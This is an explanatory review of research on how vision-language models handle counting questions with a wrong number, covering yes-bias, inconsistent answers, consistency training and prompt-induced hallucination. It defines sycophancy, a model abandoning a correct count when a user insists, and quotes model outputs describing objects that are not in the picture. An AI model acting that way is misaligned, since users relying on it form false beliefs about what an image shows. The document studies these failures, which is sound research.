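# How vision-language models answer counting questions that contain a wrong number

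## What a false count in a question is, and how well models count

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text together and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a photograph and ask how many dogs are in it. A wrong number in the question can cause problems. People miscount, misremember and mistype, so such questions come up in ordinary use. The answers also matter theoretically, because if a model says three under one wording and four under another for the same picture, it is unclear in what sense it has a view about how many things are there.

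*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, gives the example of a photograph of three waterlilies. The model answers three when asked how many flowers there are, but when asked to describe the four waterlilies, it describes four, including one that does not exist. The paper calls this prompt-induced hallucination.

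### Five ways to offer a wrong count

If an image doesn't show exactly four waterlilies, "Describe the four waterlilies" contains a false premise, something untrue that a question states or takes for granted. A wrong number can also reach the model in other ways, which call for different answers.

| How the wrong number arrives | Example, with three flowers in the picture | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
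| Asked about | "Are there four flowers?" | No, there are three. |
| Presupposed | "Describe the four flowers in the image." | A description of three flowers, with a remark that there are only three |
| Denied | "There are not four flowers. How many are there?" | Three |
| Insisted on | The model has answered three, and the user objects that there are four. | Still three, after another look |
| Stated in accompanying text | A caption reads "Four flowers on a pond." | Three, with a note that the caption is wrong |

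With a yes-or-no question, the user asks whether the number is right, so the model can just answer "no". A presupposition is harder to handle because the user is asking about something else, and the model has to volunteer a correction. The waterlily study adds "in the image" to its instruction to tie the description to what is there. Without that phrase, "describe four waterlilies" could be read as a writing exercise, and a model that complied would not have made a mistake.

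Denial is the exception because the user's statement is true. But the text still contains the number four, and a model might use that number and ignore the "not".

With insistence, the user pushes a wrong number after the model has already given the correct answer. Giving up the correct answer because the user favours another is called sycophancy. If the model had miscounted, the user's objection would be useful, and a good model would recount and change its answer. A test of sycophancy therefore has to start from an answer that the researchers know is right.

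A false count can also appear in a caption, without a user asserting it. In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) deliberately created captions with the wrong number, such as "Six dogs playing in the yard" for a picture of three dogs. They used them to train CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to give the caption with the right number a higher score.

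### From picture to number word

A vision-language model first cuts an image into small squares called patches. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, then turns the patches into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that describe what the patches contain. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels, and the model merges every block of four patches into one token (Pang, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*). One token thus covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which may hold a whole small flower or a piece of a petal.

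The visual tokens then enter a language model together with the tokens of the question, which are words or pieces of words. The visual tokens typically come first, according to *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues, 2025). A mechanism called attention lets each position in the sequence draw information from the positions before it. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the count in the answer is whichever number token it selects, such as "3" or "three".

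These models have no separate counting routine. A reasoning model may write out a tally before it answers, but it generates that tally one token at a time, like the rest of its output. The "four" in "describe the four flowers" is also a token in the sequence, and the model can attend to it just as it attends to the image patches that show petals. So a number in the text can influence the answer even when the picture shows a different number.

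Even without misleading text, a model can encode a quantity correctly and still state the wrong number. Pang and colleagues trained a very small vision-language model from scratch to count black stones in pictures of Go boards. The model practised on boards with up to 49 stones, and separately learned to count up to 99 characters in text. On boards with 50 or more stones, its accuracy fell to zero. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks each visual token for a black stone, on boards with up to 49 stones. Its totals were correct on boards with as many as 120. The model could also judge whether the number of stones on a board with 50 to 99 stones matched the number of characters in a string, with accuracy above 70%, where guessing would give 50%. So the visual tokens contained the quantity and the model could partly use it, but it still produced the wrong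 number word. Pang and colleagues report the same weakness in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, along with some noise in perception. The sharp collapse at 50 stones reflects the small model's training limits, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold in other models.

### Measuring the pull of a wrong number

Some researchers study misleading questions about colours or types of object, but counting has two advantages. The correct answer is easy to check, since people may disagree about whether a vase is blue or green but can easily agree that it holds three flowers. The experimenter can also control the exact size of the error, asking about four, five or eight flowers in the same picture while keeping every other word the same.

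The true count, N, is the number of objects in the image. The offered count is the number that the question or the user gives. The discrepancy, k, is the offered count minus the true count. If an image shows three waterlilies and the instruction is to describe four, N = 3 and k = 1. An instruction to describe two would make k = −1, but the waterlily study used only overstatements, mainly with k from 1 to 5.

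Before offering any wrong number, the experimenter asks a baseline question: "How many [objects] are there in the image?" Only images that the model counts correctly at this stage stay in the experiment. Without that filter, a model that describes four flowers might simply have miscounted. Two rates then summarise the answers to the misleading prompts:

- Prompt match = answers that give N + k ÷ all answers
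- True-count match = answers that give N ÷ all answers

The two percentages need not add up to 100%, because some answers contain no number and a model can also give a third number.

The usual source of pictures is CountBench, which Paiss and colleagues built to test CLIP. It has 540 web images, 60 for each count from two to ten, and the team checked by hand that each caption states the right number. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) lists it at 488, so the set in current use may be smaller than the original. Images with higher counts are more often flat collections of items, such as sets of icons, instead of real scenes, so a difference in results between three objects and nine may partly reflect the kind of picture.

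On CountBench, the three models in the waterlily study answered the baseline question correctly for 76.89% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B), 78.49% (Qwen2-VL-7B) and 80.32% (Janus-Pro-7B) of the images. The images each model got wrong, about 20% to 23% of the total, were dropped before the misleading prompts began.

An image can pass the filter even if the model was unsure of its count. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* also reports the probability that each model gave to the true count under the baseline question, using only images that the model had counted correctly. This probability was high for up to four objects but dropped from five onward, with the lost probability going to neighbouring numbers. A picture of two cats and a picture of nine cats can therefore both pass the filter, even though the model is much less sure of the nine.

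### How well models count when nobody misleads them

The break at about five objects appears in many tests. People likewise take in up to about four items at a glance and have to count or estimate beyond that. For models, one plausible cause is the training data. When Paiss and colleagues searched a public collection of web images for captions with a correct count, they found over 158,000 candidates for "two" and only about 100 for "ten". They noticed that caption writers tend to use "a group of" or "many" for counts above six. This fits the pattern, but they offer it as a hypothesis, and it cannot fully explain the performance of models that now count far past ten.

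Older figures were poor even for very plain pictures. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, drew between 1 and 20 identical shapes on a white background, with no overlaps. GPT-4o gave the exact number 44% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58%. The paper's abstract calls counting of a single shape type reliable, which is generous, but the misses were small, with an average error of 7% of the true count for GPT-4o and 4% for Gemini. The prompt was not quite neutral, because it illustrated the answer format with the number 7, though it added that the 7 was only an example.

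The best models of 2026 do far better than that. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on black dots and on two sets of photographs, PixMo-Count (2 to 10 objects per picture) and a selection from FSC-147 (8 to 80). The dot column below gives the highest number up to which a model counted the dots exactly at least 80% of the time. The other two columns give the share of photographs counted exactly. All figures are for direct answers, without drawing or zooming tools.

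| Model | Dots | PixMo-Count | FSC-147 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 71.1% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 65.6% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 62.2% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74.4% | 22% |

Jia and colleagues say all nine models have perfect or nearly perfect accuracy up to four dots. That is hard to reconcile with the range of 3 for Grok 4.20, but that range is based on only 50 dot pictures, and its statistical interval runs from 3 to 20. The larger difference between models is fairly secure. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in all 50 pictures, which had up to 60 dots, while several models in the same test became unreliable at around seven.

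Even when their answers are called "direct", most of these models do hidden reasoning first. With that reasoning switched off, GPT-5 mini's range shrank from seven dots to two. Deng and colleagues found a similar benefit from reasoning in Qwen3.5, where thinking mode raised accuracy on their counting benchmark by 10.6 to 15.4 percentage points, depending on model size.

Objects in photographs remain harder to count than dots, even when there are few of them. For ordinary photographs with up to 20 objects, Deng and colleagues report 76.4% exact answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 92.9% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the direct successor of a model in the waterlily study, so the gap gives a rough idea of how far the models in the detailed wrong-count experiments lag behind models like Qwen3.5-397B. Accuracy was much lower on synthetic images packed with symbols, where Gemini 3.1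 Pro gave the exact count 49% of the time and most open models did so less than 10% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 shows the same unevenness. *Visual Thinking* (Kielar and Chaudhari, 2026) let it zoom, crop and tile at a very high reasoning setting. It was almost perfect on pictures of fruit, with an average error of 0.02. On PixMo-Count it was exact for 83.37% of images, a little below a specialised segmentation model that took a fraction of a second per picture. In dense scenes it often counted a few patches and extrapolated. On FSC-147 these estimates were off by 10.5 objects on average, while counts from the boxes it drew around individual objects were off by 30.

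Models that count well elsewhere miscount scenes with mirrors and glass. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked 40 models to count every visible appearance of an object, including reflections. The correct answer averaged about 11. Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 2.7 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra by about 3, and human participants by 0.037. These scenes are deliberately hard, so the results reveal little about how well models count three flowers on a pond, but they show that frontier models still cannot count exactly in all scenes.

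A model that counts well can still accept a false premise in a question. Deng and colleagues asked models how many objects of some kind were in a picture that contained none, a question with a false premise but no number in it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered zero 95.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest counters in the dot test, did so only 55.2% of the time, the lowest score of any model tested. The researchers suspect that training for detailed description makes a model less likely to report that nothing is there, but they did not test this.

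## Yes-or-no questions that name a wrong number

A model can correct a wrong number in "Are there four flowers?" just by answering "no", but it can also easily get a yes-or-no question right by accident. A model that always says yes will get a perfect score on a test that asks only about true counts.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a picture shows three flowers and a test asks "Are there three flowers?" and "Are there five flowers?" A model that says yes both times scores 50%, and it would get the same score without seeing the picture. A model that says no both times also scores 50%. Researchers tell such models apart by reporting the "yes" ratio, the share of answers that are yes.

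| How the model answers | Accuracy on "three?" and "five?" | "Yes" ratio | Accuracy on "three?" and "four?" | "Yes" ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to every number | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| No to every number | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Yes to two, three and four | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Yes to three only | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |

If an image shows three objects and a model says yes when asked whether there are two, three or four, the model can estimate the count roughly. It would get a perfect score on a test that used five as the wrong number, but would seem unable to count at all if the test used four. A score therefore means little unless we know which wrong numbers the test used.

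If half the questions name the true count and half a wrong one, the two figures together show how often a model accepts a wrong count. Write *t* for the share of true counts it accepts and *w* for the share of wrong counts it accepts:

- Accuracy = (*t* + 1 − *w*) ÷ 2
- "Yes" ratio = (*t* + *w*) ÷ 2
- Therefore *w* = "yes" ratio − accuracy + 0.5

Two models can both score 60% but differ in how often they accept a wrong count. A model that answers "yes" to 50% of the questions accepts 40% of the wrong counts, while one that answers "yes" to 90% of the questions accepts 80% of them.

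### How often models accept a wrong count

The main test of this kind is *Quantity Matters*, by Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024). They used MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which people have marked the objects, and took the number of marks as the true count. About 68% of the answers in the raw data were "one", so they capped the questions for each combination of object and count at 50, which left 20,200 questions. They also left out objects that weren't in the picture.

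The question was "There are *n* [objects] in this picture, is that correct? Answer yes or no." The number *n* was the true count, the model's earlier answer to "how many?", or a number drawn from an even mix of the true count and numbers near it. The four models were InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-v2 and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, all open models from 2023. The column for wrong counts below is calculated with the formula above, and the other columns are published results.

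| Model | Yes to the true count | Accuracy on the mix | "Yes" ratio on the mix | Yes to wrong counts (calculated) | Yes to its own count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.9% | 64.9% | 60.4% | 46% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.5% | 60.4% | 65.6% | 55% | 92.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.2% | 51.3% | 98.4% | 97% | 94.8% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 75.1% | 61.8% | 63.9% | 52% | 74.2% |

The calculation assumes that exactly half the mixed questions named a wrong number. This assumption seems safe, because the same arithmetic also gives how often each model accepts true counts, and the result is always within one percentage point of the measured figure.

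InstructBLIP said yes to nearly everything, so its score looks almost perfect on true counts alone. The other three models accepted true counts more often than wrong ones, so they did use the picture, but they accepted about half of the wrong counts. The larger LLaVA did worse here than the smaller one.

These models counted poorly even when the question contained no number. When Zhang and colleagues asked "how many?", the answers were off by about two objects on average, compared with 3.56 for random guesses from one to ten. Unlike the waterlily study, *Quantity Matters* kept the pictures that a model had miscounted, so we can't tell from the table whether a model accepted a wrong number because it miscounted or because it tends to agree. The published figures also pool all the wrong numbers, so they don't show how acceptance changed with how far the number was from the right one. The choice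 of wrong number matters too because some wrong numbers are more familiar than the right one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of the familiar three.

An older experiment used several wrong numbers for each image. In *Seeing past words*, Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues (2020) took "how many" questions from an existing dataset and turned the answer options into statements. For one photograph, the statements were "There are 2 magnets on the bottom of the fridge" and the same sentence with 3, 4 and 5. The model had to judge whether each statement matched the image.

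ViLBERT, an early model trained on images and captions, accepted 78% of the right sentences and 76% of the wrong ones, so its answers hardly depended on the number. These rates come from figures the paper labels "precision", which fit its overall accuracy only if they are the shares of right and wrong sentences judged correctly. ViLBERT's accuracy was 37.6%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, because it accepted most sentences and most were wrong. Rejecting every sentence would have scored about 75%. A version of ViLBERT with further training on twelve tasks, including visual question answering, accepted 74% of the right sentences and 41% of the wrong ones.

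Parcalabescu and colleagues also compared the scores that a model gave to a right and a wrong sentence about the same image. This removes the effect of any lean towards yes, because only the order of the two scores matters. LXMERT, another early model, ranked the right sentence higher 73% of the time, although its yes-or-no answers had been close to chance. ViLBERT ranked the right sentence higher 57% of the time.

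Even a model that ranks the sentences well may do so because it has learned which numbers are usually right. The researchers tested this by training both versions of ViLBERT on pictures with even counts and testing them on pictures with odd counts. The models then ranked the right sentence higher only 11% to 18% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had apparently learned to favour the numbers that were right in training.

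### Contradictory answers about one picture

A picture can't contain exactly three flowers and exactly five, so asking a model about both numbers can reveal an error even if nobody knows the true count. In *Are Red Roses Red?*, Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019) developed this idea into a general test of consistency, using rules that turn a question and its answer into follow-up questions. For example, if the answer to "How many birds?" is one, the answer to "Are there 2 birds?" must be no.

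One model in their study gave these answers about a single photograph:

- How many birds? One.
- Is there 1 bird? No.
- Are there 2 birds? Yes.
- Are there any birds? No.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three models of the time on follow-up yes-or-no questions that named a number one higher than the right one. The models correctly said no only 35%, 32% and 22% of the time, although guessing would give 50%. The model with a special counting module scored lowest. The researchers found a plausible reason in the training data, where 12.3% of the answers contained a number but only 0.3% of the questions did. This gave the models many examples of producing a number but very few of checking one.

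Zhang and colleagues measured the same problem in the later models and distinguished two forms of it. In one, which they call "inner inconsistency," a model says yes to counts that exclude each other. LLaVA, for instance, agreed both that a picture contained one motorcycle and that it contained two. Zhang and colleagues compared answers about the true count with those about the model's own count and found a contradiction rate of 41%.

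The paper calls the 41% very high because random answers would contradict each other only about 25% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair because the 25% assumes a model that answers yes half the time. A model that randomly answered yes 75% of the time would accept both numbers 56% of the time. So the 41% doesn't show that the models did worse than chance, and much of it could come from a general tendency to answer yes.

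"Outer inconsistency" means that a model's answers to different kinds of question contradict each other. For example, a model might answer "four" to "how many?" and then say no when asked whether there are four. The models rejected their own count 16.5% of the time on average, excluding InstructBLIP, which agreed with nearly everything.

The models did worse at comparing objects. The researchers asked which of two objects was more numerous, and about 25% of the answers changed when they swapped the order of the objects in the question. In a multiple-choice version, around 80% of the answers were inconsistent after the swap, in some cases because the model kept choosing the same letter. The comparisons agreed with the models' own counts only 32% of the time, about the rate expected from random answers.

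MERLIM, a benchmark that Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023) describe in *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, also tests whether a model confirms its own count. They first asked the model how many objects of one kind were in a picture. If it answered five for books, they asked "Are there five books?" about the same picture, and they counted a yes as consistent even if five was wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed its first answer more than 80% of the time. Most other models, including InstructBLIP, did so close to 50% of the time.

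The consistent answer in this test is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would score 100%. The LLaVA result alone therefore doesn't show that the model treats its own count differently from other numbers. The figures in *Quantity Matters* do show this, since the same LLaVA model said yes to 84% of its own counts and to about 46% of wrong numbers near the true count. InstructBLIP showed no such difference, saying yes to 95% of its own counts and 97% of wrong numbers.

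InstructBLIP agreed with almost everything in one study but only about half the time in the other, which may be because the questions were worded differently. Zhang and colleagues stated the number as a fact and then asked "is that correct?", while Villa and colleagues just asked whether there were that many. Neither study compared the two wordings.

In *Counting Circuits*, Che, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of numbers. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the prompt "There are K [objects] in the image, Yes or No?" for every K from 0 to 100. The model said yes to a run of neighbouring numbers, which they call a "Yes Band". For a few clearly visible umbrellas, the band was narrow and stable. In harder scenes it was wider, and the answers switched back and forth near its edges. For dense crowds, the researchers replaced the numbers with phrases such as "tens of" and "hundreds of",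 and the model could still identify the right order of magnitude.

Some contradictions may therefore come from a rough estimate of the quantity. A model that accepts eight, nine and ten for a picture of nine cats is inconsistent, because at most one of those counts can be exact, but it clearly has some information about the quantity, whereas accepting every number from 0 to 100 would show none. Che and colleagues present the bands as curves for example scenes and give no overall acceptance rates, so their result can't be compared directly with the 46% to 97% for the older models.

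### Training for consistency

If models contradict themselves because they have rarely had to check a number, practice should help. Ribeiro and colleagues added their automatically generated follow-up questions to the training data. Consistency on new questions of the same kinds, including ones without numbers, rose from 72–75% to 94–95%. It rose much less on follow-up questions written by people, from about 73% to 77%, because the models had partly learned the patterns of the generated questions.

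Zhang and colleagues tried a similar remedy, combining two tasks in each training example to train the model to give consistent answers. In one type of example, the model had to say whether there were *m* objects and then how many there were, with an answer such as "No. 5." In the other, it had to say which of two kinds of object was more numerous and then give both counts. They trained only the small component that connects the vision encoder to the language model.

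The headline gain is 8% over ordinary training on "how many?" questions. That is a relative improvement in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every count equal weight however often it occurs. In absolute terms the gains were small:

| Model | Macro-F1 before training | After ordinary training | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.186 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.201 | 0.235 | 0.255 |
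| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.195 | 0.219 | 0.228 |

The consistency method also used more training examples, 333,000 compared with 233,000. When training used only the yes-or-no examples, which made the amounts of data equal, macro-F1 rose slightly for two models and stayed the same for InstructBLIP, while the average counting error got worse for all three. The extra data may therefore explain part of the gain. The researchers also tested the trained models only on "how many?" questions, so it is unclear whether the models became any better at rejecting a wrong number.

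### Whether models still lean towards yes

The tendency to answer yes isn't specific to counting. A common explanation, which *CAST* (2026) repeats from earlier research, is that developers trained the models mainly on instructions for which yes was the right answer. The tendency may also come from the underlying language model. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports a high proportion of yes answers to questions about objects even when the model received no image. With images, the proportion generally rose as the questions got harder.

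Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, measured the lean toward yes on six benchmarks with paired questions, where the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other. None of the six is specifically about counting. On Winoground, which tests captions that differ only in word order, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes 95% of the time. Its accuracy was 53%, but it answered both questions correctly in only 7% of the pairs. On MME, which includes questions about landmarks and film posters, the same model said yes only 42% of the time, although half the right answers were yes.

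Chan and colleagues conclude that the model answers yes by default when the answer depends on fine detail. The difference between three flowers and four could well be such a detail, but they did not test that.

Methods that reduce the lean towards yes can overshoot. *CAST* uses captions to steer a model's attention. On 3,000 questions about whether an object is present, half of them about absent objects, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes 274 times and no 140 times. With this method, wrong yes answers fell to 120, but wrong no answers rose to 223. Total errors fell from 414 to 343, so the model improved, though part of the change was a shift from yes towards no.

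Some newer models still favour "yes". *VaPR* (2025) found this bias in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL on NaturalBench, one of the paired benchmarks. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the models answered "no" more often than "yes".

Text-only language models can lean towards either yes or no. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that phrasing a question as yes-or-no significantly changed the answers in English, German and Polish. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the lean in English was towards no. In that paper's own tests, some models leaned strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. The paper suggests that calibration could often remove such a lean. In one version, researchers estimate a model's preference from an input with no content, then adjust its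 answers to offset that preference.

There appear to be no published "yes" ratios specifically for wrong-count questions for the strongest models of late 2026. These models count better than earlier ones, so they should reject a wrong number more easily, at least in simple pictures. But the size and direction of any remaining bias toward "yes" or "no" would have to be measured for each model.

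## Asking a model to describe more objects than the picture shows

"Describe the 4 flowers in the image" is an instruction, so a model can't answer it with a simple no. If the picture shows three flowers, a model that follows the instruction literally has to describe one that isn't there. William Rudman, Michal Golovanevsky and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, published in the proceedings of the ACL conference in July 2026. Because they tested several wrong numbers for each picture, their study is also the main evidence on whether it matters which wrong number a prompt contains.

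### How the experiment worked

For each of the three models, Rudman and colleagues first dropped the CountBench pictures that the model had miscounted. They then prompted the model with "Describe the N+k [objects] in the image", where N is the true number of objects and k ranges from 1 to 5. For a picture of three waterlilies, they asked the model to describe from 4 to 8 waterlilies. In extra runs, they set k to 10, 20 and 50.

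The model could write up to 75 tokens, enough for a few sentences. A program took the first number in the answer and compared it with the true count and the offered count. It skipped negated numbers, such as the eight in "there are not eight waterlilies".

Scoring each answer by its first number is objective, but it doesn't capture whether the answer mentions the mistake in the request. For example, "The image shows three waterlilies" matches the true count without mentioning the mistake. The researchers don't report how often the models' answers mentioned it.

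The version of CountBench they used has 491 pictures. Their accuracy figures cover only pictures with two to nine objects. The percentages are consistent with a total of 437 such pictures, so we can work out how many each model kept. The match rates in the table are averages over k = 1 to 5.

| Model | Pictures kept, 2–4 objects (calculated) | Pictures kept, 5–9 objects (calculated) | Prompt match | True-count match | Neither |
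|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 148 | 188 | 42.58% | 45.68% | 11.74% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 147 | 196 | 56.51% | 37.70% | 5.79% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 142 | 209 | 64.10% | 30.54% | 5.36% |

All three models had just counted these same pictures correctly. Janus-Pro repeated the wrong number most often, although it was the best at plain counting, and LLaVA-OneVision, the worst at counting, repeated it least often. This is weak evidence of a trend because there are only three models and their counting differs little, but counting well clearly didn't stop Janus-Pro from repeating the wrong number. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL are built on the same language model, Qwen2, but their prompt match differs by 14 percentage points, so the vision encoder or the later training must also matter.

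Rudman and colleagues attribute the "neither" column to answers that contain no number, but that is probably only part of the explanation. When they sort the answers by how the number is written, they class 53% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers as incorrect, about ten points more than the share that match the number in the prompt. Most of the model's "neither" answers therefore seem to give a third number, different from both the true count and the one in the prompt.

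### Few objects and many objects

When the picture showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true count. In roughly 20% to 40% of cases, they instead repeated the number in the prompt, mainly when it was only one too high. For a picture of three waterlilies, "describe the 4" was therefore more likely to mislead them than "describe the 8".

When pictures showed more than four objects, the size of the error made almost no difference. The share of answers that matched the prompt's count rose towards 80–90% whether that count was one or five too high, and almost no answers gave the true count. The extra runs gave much the same result. When one instruction asked for fifty-nine cats and the picture showed nine, the models described fifty-nine.

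LLaVA-OneVision was a partial exception. When the offered count was 10, 20 or 50 too high, it still sometimes gave the true count, though it too mostly repeated the offered number once there were enough objects. The averages in the table suggest that a repetition rate of 80–90% is too high for this model even at small discrepancies. Its overall rate was 42.58%. If it never repeated the offered count for the 148 pictures with two to four objects, it would have had to do so for about 76% of the other 188. Any repetitions among the 148 would make that percentage lower.

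For Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, the averages do fit a rate of 80–90% for repeating the offered count when the picture shows more than four objects. But if Janus-Pro's rate was 90%, it must also have repeated the offered count about 26% of the time with two to four objects. Prompts with k = 1 can't account for all of that, because they make up only a fifth of the prompts, so Janus-Pro must sometimes have accepted larger errors about small groups too. Qwen2-VL did this in at least one published example. When told to describe 52 wine glasses in a picture of two, it described 52, "arranged in a grid pattern, with 13 rows and 4 columns".

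The rates for individual counts are based on few pictures. Depending on the model, only 26 to 30 pictures of seven objects passed the filter, so a rate of 85% would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. Asking about five wrong numbers per picture doesn't reduce this much, because the answers about one picture are likely to be similar. CountBench pictures with higher counts also tend to be of a different kind, so a cleaner test of the threshold would add objects to a single scene one at a time.

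The wrong number always appeared in the prompt as a digit, and some models seem to have copied it directly. Janus-Pro used a digit in 44% of its answers, and nearly all of those were wrong. When it wrote the number as a word, it was right slightly more often than wrong. Qwen2-VL showed a similar split, with digits in 28% of its answers and almost none of them correct. But LLaVA-OneVision used digits in only 8% of its answers and often repeated the wrong number as a word, so copying the digit can't be the whole explanation. The researchers then switched off parts of the models called attention heads, which greatly reduced the copying.

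### Whether low confidence explains the pattern

Rudman and colleagues suggest that a model corrects a wrong number when it is confident in its own count. In a made-up example, a model answering the baseline question might give "three" a probability of 95% and "four" only 3% for a picture of three waterlilies, but give "nine" 50% and "ten" 20% for a picture of nine cats. Both pictures pass the filter, but if the model is then told to describe four waterlilies or ten cats, the wrong number was already far more likely for the cats.

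The measured probabilities roughly follow this shape. They drop from five objects onward, which is also where the models begin to repeat almost any count they are given.

Those two trends could match by coincidence, so the researchers also compared individual answers. They calculated the correlation between the baseline probability and whether the model went along with the wrong number. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and 1 would mean a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in the answers that a linear relationship accounts for.

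| Model | Correlation | Share accounted for (calculated) | Share left over (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.37 | 14% | 86% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.46 | 21% | 79% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.1 | 1% | 99% |

Confidence therefore leaves most of the variation unexplained, and for LLaVA-OneVision it explains almost nothing. These shares probably understate the relationship a little. An answer either repeats the offered count or doesn't, and a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome usually stays well below 1 even when the underlying relationship is strong. The filter also removed many of the pictures where model confidence was lowest, which tends to weaken a correlation.

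The correlations could also overstate the effect of confidence. Pictures with more objects lower a model's confidence, and they may also make it repeat the prompt for some other reason. Low confidence and repeating the prompt would then be correlated even if confidence had no effect. To rule this out, one would compare pictures that show the same number of objects but leave the model more or less sure of the count. Rudman and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They also don't make clear whether they used the baseline probability of the true count or of the offered count. If their account is right, the correlation should be negative for the true count and positive for the offered count. Since all three correlations are positive, they presumably used the offered count or left out a minus sign.

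Plain counting accuracy doesn't closely match the threshold. All three models counted six objects correctly 86% to 89% of the time, about as well as three objects. They did much worse with five (66% to 75%) and seven (48% to 56%), which the researchers attribute to some numbers appearing more often than others in the training data. If resistance to a wrong number depended on the ability to count, the models should have become more resistant again at six, but the researchers describe no such recovery. This doesn't refute their explanation, which is about confidence rather than accuracy, but the models would have to lack confidence at six despite counting accurately.

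Probability spreading to neighbouring numbers can explain why a model accepts ten cats, and why it accepts four waterlilies more readily than eight. It fits less well with fifty-nine cats. The researchers published baseline probabilities only up to five above the true count, but a model that answers "nine" seems very unlikely to give "fifty-nine" any real probability. To explain fifty-nine cats, we need a different version of the account, in which the model follows the number in the text, however implausible, when the picture only weakly supports any particular count. That version fits the results above four objects better, but it doesn't explain why Qwen2-VL accepted 52 wine glasses in a picture of two.

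Studies of other conflicts between text and image support the broad idea. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) found, across several models and datasets, that the more uncertain a model is about the text relative to the image, the less likely it is to follow the text, and vice versa. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) found that blurring an image moved four small open models towards the answer in the accompanying text. Neither result is about the counting prompts, but a similar blurring experiment could test whether uncertainty is the cause, which the correlations above can't do. If it is, blurring a picture of three waterlilies should make a model more likely to describe four.

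### Whether the models are only following an instruction

Rudman and colleagues accept that a language model could answer "Describe 4 waterlilies" as a writing exercise without hallucinating. They argue that their experiment is different because the prompt says "in the image" and the models describe extra objects as if they were there.

The published answers contain a good deal of invented detail:

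- For two pairs of leggings, Qwen2-VL described three and gave the third its own look, white with no pattern.
- For two full wine glasses, it described four and added that "the other two wineglasses are empty".
- For four aerobatic planes, Janus-Pro described nine, with four in the top row and five in the bottom row.
- For four vintage cars in a two-by-two grid, LLaVA-OneVision described five in a two-by-three grid, which would have room for six.

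The practical complaint is justified, because a user who couldn't see the picture would form false beliefs about it. The details are weaker evidence about the cause, since a model that treated the prompt as a writing exercise would also invent empty wine glasses.

The difference between few and many objects is better evidence against the objection. The instruction has the same wording for three objects as for nine, so a model that simply carried it out would describe the offered number every time. But all three models usually gave the true count when there were few objects, so the picture affects whether they comply. They may still fall back on the instruction when the count is uncertain, in which case following instructions and low confidence would both be part of the explanation.

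It is also unclear how much the words "in the image" help. Rudman and colleagues left them out of the prompts in a second experiment, which used pictures of objects with a known colour and instructions like "Describe the purple banana" for a yellow one. Qwen2-VL accepted the wrong colour 80% of the time, Janus-Pro 85% and LLaVA-OneVision 99%. LLaVA-OneVision had been the most resistant of the three to wrong counts but was the least resistant to wrong colours. The rates were much higher overall for colours than for counts, but since both the subject and the wording changed, we can't say whether the missing phrase contributed.

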